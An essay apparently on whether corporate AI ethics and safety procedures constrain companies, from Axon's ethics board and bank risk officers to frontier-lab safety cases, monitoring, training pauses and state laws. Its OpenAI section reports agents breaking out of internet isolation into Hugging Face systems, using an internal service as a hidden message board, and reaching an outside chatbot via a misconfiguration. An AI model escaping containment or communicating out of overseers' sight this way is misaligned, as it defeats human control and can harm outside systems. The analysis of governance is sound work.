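Axon, the Taser maker, created an AI ethics board in 2018 but gave it no veto. In June 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. An advisory board thus contributed to a company withholding a product. In December 2025, however, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

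In 2022 Axon consulted the board about a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones for use in schools. This plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Axon's chief executive paused the project within days, amid public criticism, but nine board members resigned anyway, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Axon then set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which, like the board, can only give advice.

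Axon's ethics board acted as a genuine ethics office in that it gave specific advice and published its reasons. But it had little power. It could not refuse approval, Axon did not consistently follow its advice, and the company replaced it and carried on with its business. The board looks symbolic by the criteria of Biddle and colleagues, although it helped to change a decision in 2019.

Biddle and colleagues could reply that power comes in degrees and that the board had a little of it in 2019, perhaps because its approval helped Axon's reputation. But if a little power is enough, few boards will count as symbolic. The criteria seem better at predicting whether an office will win a serious dispute than at showing whether it has any influence. Whether Axon was ethics washing is also debatable, because it had said openly that the board could not veto its plans.

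### Can a control officer make things worse?

The studies above mostly describe ethics staff who achieve too little. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, whose research Metcalf, Moss and boyd cite, had a more worrying finding, that banks which appointed chief risk officers went on to make greater use of new and complex derivatives. Derivatives are financial contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a share price. Their 2017 article, *The Hazards of Expert Control*, covers 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010, a period when many banks appointed chief risk officers.

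Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose two mechanisms. One is that risk officers brought their own professional agenda. They saw their job as getting the best return for a given level of risk, and derivatives looked like a good tool for this. The other, which they call "organisational licensing", is that managers of trading desks felt less need to watch their own risks once the bank had an expert in charge of risk. The study is observational, so it can't fully rule out that banks appointed risk officers partly because they already planned to take on more complicated business.

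The first mechanism probably transfers poorly, since the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted more caution and had no stake in riskier products. Licensing transfers better, since Ali and colleagues found product teams that treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all the work to the ethics staff. But an ethics office can only make a team relax if the team knows the office exists, and five of the six product managers who replied to the researchers had not heard of one. The danger should therefore be greatest where an office is well known and trusted but can't check everything.

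The banking result also seems to conflict with the finding by Hadley and colleagues that finance has some of the strongest review boards. Both could be right, because a board that must approve each model has a different job from an officer who manages a bank's overall balance of risk and return, and the boards were operating more than a decade after Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's data end. The comparison is a reason to examine what a control officer has to achieve before assuming that appointing one reduces risk.

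### The products that never appear

Defenders of internal ethics work can argue that outsiders see a biased sample. If a review team stops nine of every ten harmful products a company proposes, the public sees only the tenth, and the company's record looks like that of a company that proposed one harmful product and reviewed nothing. Hadley and colleagues found that this invisibility also affects careers. One interviewee said that people who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because preventing a failure doesn't show up in the usual performance measures.

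Some decisions have become public. In 2021 Reuters reported that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm's request for AI to help decide whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about bias. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, Microsoft had restricted software that mimics voices, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial recognition system. These accounts came from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who naturally chose examples that reflected well on them. Even so, the companies gave up or limited specific business, which is hard to explain if their reviews were only for show.

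These cases don't show how often reviews succeed. An office that quietly stopped a great deal would leave no more public record of it than one that never stopped anything, so the defenders' argument weakens the case from public scandals but doesn't prove that internal ethics works. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) looks for examples of what has worked and finds many points where people can put pressure on companies, but "no guaranteed outcomes".

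A second defence is that procedures give staff leverage. An engineer who objects to a product on their own has to persuade a manager, whereas a compulsory assessment brings in a committee whether or not the manager likes it. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed saw some value even in checklists, because a worrying answer could bring in an expert. Many pointed to privacy and security, where companies already have formal checks, as models. They also agreed that regulation with financial penalties would get leaders' attention, though some feared rules that were too uniform.

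Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, object to wholesale scepticism about technology because it leaves no room to compare imperfect policies. The same objection applies to wholesale scepticism about ethics procedures, since a board with a veto is very different from a council that meets four times a year. But Watson and colleagues also say that self-regulation by AI developers has proved ineffective so far.

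The defence is a problem for anyone who objects to ethics becoming part of management. In the Reuters cases, panels of executives or other leaders made the decisions, and the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed most often credited success to integration with ordinary corporate controls. Ethics staff seem to gain authority when a company treats their work as seriously as legal or financial risk, which is much what Metcalf, Moss and boyd feared. Their worry about what such a process leaves out still stands, because a review board can insist that a hiring model treat men and women equally without ever asking whether the company should let software choose its employees.

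## What does the critique imply for safety governance at frontier labs?

Frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, worry about harms such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or breaking out of the computers it runs on. These differ from the harms Metcalf, Moss and boyd had in mind, but the labs' response is also largely procedural, relying on thresholds, reviews and written arguments. If the critics are right, these procedures deserve trust only so far as they can stop something the company wants to do. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed work on their most capable models, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

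### The case for borrowing from banks and airlines

Some researchers think the labs have too little conventional risk management. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) recommends a model that banks and many other companies use to divide responsibility for risk among operating teams, risk staff and internal auditors.

At an AI company, the operating teams are the researchers and engineers who build a model, and their managers. They are responsible for controlling its risks day to day. Risk, compliance and legal staff advise them, set common methods and challenge decisions that look too dangerous. Internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs properly, and report to the board rather than to the chief executive.

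Suppose a team wants to train a model on web-search tasks. The team would have to show that the model can reach only a stored copy of the web. Risk staff would question the evidence and perhaps ask for another test of the network. Some months later, internal auditors would pick a few training runs, find out whether anyone had made these checks, and tell the board if nobody had.

Schuett expects the model to expose risks that nobody is responsible for, make risk management more effective and help boards oversee executives. Board oversight matters most here, because a board that hears about risk only from executives can't easily tell when they are wrong. In a later article on internal audit at frontier developers, Schuett concedes that senior managers may capture the auditors and that auditors may lack the skill to recognise a bad practice, but still considers internal audit an obvious first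 step.

Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that other industries have refined their risk management over decades, and that frontier developers have adopted few of the principles. Their framework has four components: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A lab would decide how much risk is tolerable and turn this into measurable thresholds, each paired with a required level of protection. For instance, a model that scored above a certain level on hacking tests would need a specified level of security before work on it could continue. Labs already publish safety frameworks that work roughly like this, stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Campos and colleagues want labs to make these frameworks more rigorous and to do much of this risk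 management before the final training run.

This is close to the managerialist belief that methods transfer between organisations, but advocates hold it in a fairly weak form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists, for each standard part of risk management, the difficulties that frontier AI introduces and the problems that remain open. Someone who thought management worked the same way everywhere would see little need for such a list. Internal audit also reduces managers' authority, since it gives the board information that doesn't pass through them. The paper reserves the term "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. This excludes simply accepting a risk, which Metcalf and colleagues feared companies would come to do.

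These proposals rest mainly on comparisons with other industries, which weakens them. Neither Schuett nor Campos and colleagues show that labs with these structures have fewer accidents, and the banks' experience with chief risk officers suggests that expert control can backfire.

### Four questions for a lab

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark did not write about today's frontier labs, and nor did Metcalf and colleagues. The following questions are therefore inferences from their work and from the later studies of ethics staff:

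- Who can stop a project?
- Can anyone challenge business decisions, including the decision to train a more powerful model?
- Who sets the safety thresholds, and who may revise them?
- Do the procedures change what the company does?

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has the most detailed public record. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also used an internal software service as a message board between agents that should not have been able to communicate. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

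On 20 September an agent working on a search task exploited a network misconfiguration and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then kept training and evaluation of its most capable models on hold until 1 October. These details come from *OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), a Japanese news site's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, and the company's earlier incident reports.

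OpenAI paused training over something as small as a question to a chatbot because it had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring had worked, but the model had reached the internet. A safety case can thus be more useful than a checklist, because it sets out in advance which assumptions have to hold for work to continue.

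In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

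Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. The engineers whom Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins studied did not have the influence that these researchers had.

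So the procedures did change what OpenAI did. Whether they made it safer is less clear. A run of breaches, each followed by an investigation, a repair and a restart, looks uncomfortably like the normalization of deviance at NASA. The important difference is that NASA grew more tolerant of the damage it found, whereas OpenAI, by its own account, has become stricter. Frontier training now runs without any internet connection, behind three layers of isolation, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. (Somebody still has to give the order, so this figure isn't directly comparable with September's two and a half hours.)

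However, the repairs did not remove every weakness. Three weeks after training resumed, the outside AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

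### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's case is different because no incident forced it to act. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January.

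Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate a median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is presumably so short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and better methods can make up for most of a late start.

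Amodei and Lifland could both be right. Six weeks measures what the delay may cost Anthropic commercially, while two to three days estimates how much later the danger arrives. The second figure is closer to the outcome that matters, but it doesn't account for the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its models from theft or to train a better-behaved one, a forecast of when capabilities arrive would not include the benefit. Nobody outside the company can yet check whether it has done either.

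A less eye-catching commitment may do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommends that legislators start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

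### Is the race itself open to question?

Greene and colleagues complained in 2019 that drafters of AI principles discussed how to build AI but rarely whether to build it. In 2026 the heads of labs openly discuss how fast to build, an expensive business decision. They are less open about whether to take part in the race at all. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. OpenAI likewise writes that competition "drives progress, gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

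Amodei justifies competing by arguing for a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a responsible practice and the others copy it. He encourages this partly through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Amodei is in effect trying to use institutional isomorphism for good. But Metcalf and colleagues' worry about copying still applies, since an impressive policy is easier to see than a well-secured network. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

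Mowshowitz also makes the objection that comes closest to the critique of managerialism, although he doesn't use the word. He thinks Amodei's strategy depends on the belief that "operational excellence", with a moderate amount of caution, can reduce AI risk to an acceptable level. This belief only partly resembles the managerialist faith in better management, because Amodei relies on technical work, such as looking inside models to see what they are doing, as well as on good governance. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

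The disagreement is about how much people know. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland and his colleagues think this would take many years of slowdown, because they don't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If they are right, a lab could follow every procedure and still build something it can't control. The critique of corporate ethics can't settle this question, but it does suggest that a company with a commercial interest in one answer shouldn't be the only judge.

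### Who decides?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend safeguards. Senior executives make the final decision to approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In the stages OpenAI described in November, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. If the evidence is thin, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

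Like Axon's ethics board, the advisory group has no veto, which would count against it by Biddle and colleagues' criteria. But its members are OpenAI leaders, who are harder to ignore than outside academics. It also has the deciding vote on one matter. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish details of an incident, and if people disagree, the group decides.

Some of the companies' own staff doubt this is enough. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. Some of them think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, which is good evidence that the doubts exist but not of how many employees share them. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements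 could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

Anthropic's point about internal models is important because a lab can take risks without releasing anything. At OpenAI, a model that staff use for work can reach the internet, the company's messaging system and its source code. The July break-in involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A review of releases alone would have missed it, so a safety team needs the power to stop training and internal use as well.

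The companies also write their own thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes how OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August, when it expected a model to approach the framework's highest category of hacking ability. Models in this category need safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI had a good reason for the rewrite, since the July incident had shown that its controls were inadequate. But a company that wanted to avoid its own limits would rewrite them at the same point. Anthropic's decision to demand a higher standard for its next model raises a similar problem, because the company could also lower the standard without anyone else's approval.

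### What can outsiders check?

Three American states now require large frontier developers to make some of this public. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the laws' main duties, listed below.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
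| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly. California, for example, can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. But the company still writes the framework, and the fines are modest. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

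The Illinois audits are the most ambitious of these requirements, and *The Audit Society*, a 1997 book by the accounting scholar Michael Power, gives a reason to be careful about them. Power studied the rapid spread of auditing in Britain from the 1980s. Auditors usually can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems of control. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors look for. An audit can then verify that the paperwork is in order while revealing little about the work itself, yet it still reassures the public. Power also saw an opposite danger, that audit requirements reshape the work and people start to do whatever is easiest to document.

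The September incident shows how this could happen at a lab. An auditor could have correctly confirmed that OpenAI had a safety case and a monitoring system, but finding the flaw in the network settings would have required testing the network. Decoupling could also occur in how OpenAI handles regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, is separate from the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. This may be harmless, as the internal framework goes beyond the law in places. But an auditor who checked only the legal document could miss the rules that OpenAI's executives apply.

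The best reply to Power is that outside auditors can examine more than paperwork. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities that remained after OpenAI had investigated, made repairs and resumed training. They had no product to launch and, unlike the ethics workers in earlier studies, no manager at OpenAI to please. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who would verify that safety practices "operate as described". Anthropic has begun to work with some, but for now they depend on the company's cooperation and could lose access if they become too troublesome. A legal right of access would remove much of this weakness. The value of the Illinois audits will depend heavily on whether auditors can test systems as well as read documents.

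None of the duties in the table lets a regulator stop a training run. Amodei thinks governments should be able to stop internal training and use as well as commercial releases, with a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that they should have this power but doubts any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A government could also make mistakes or favour one company over another. But it would not be judging its own product, and Lifland thinks giving it this power is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

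Courts could provide a further check. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Under that rule, even if audits became a ritual, a lab with perfect paperwork could still have to pay for the harm it caused.
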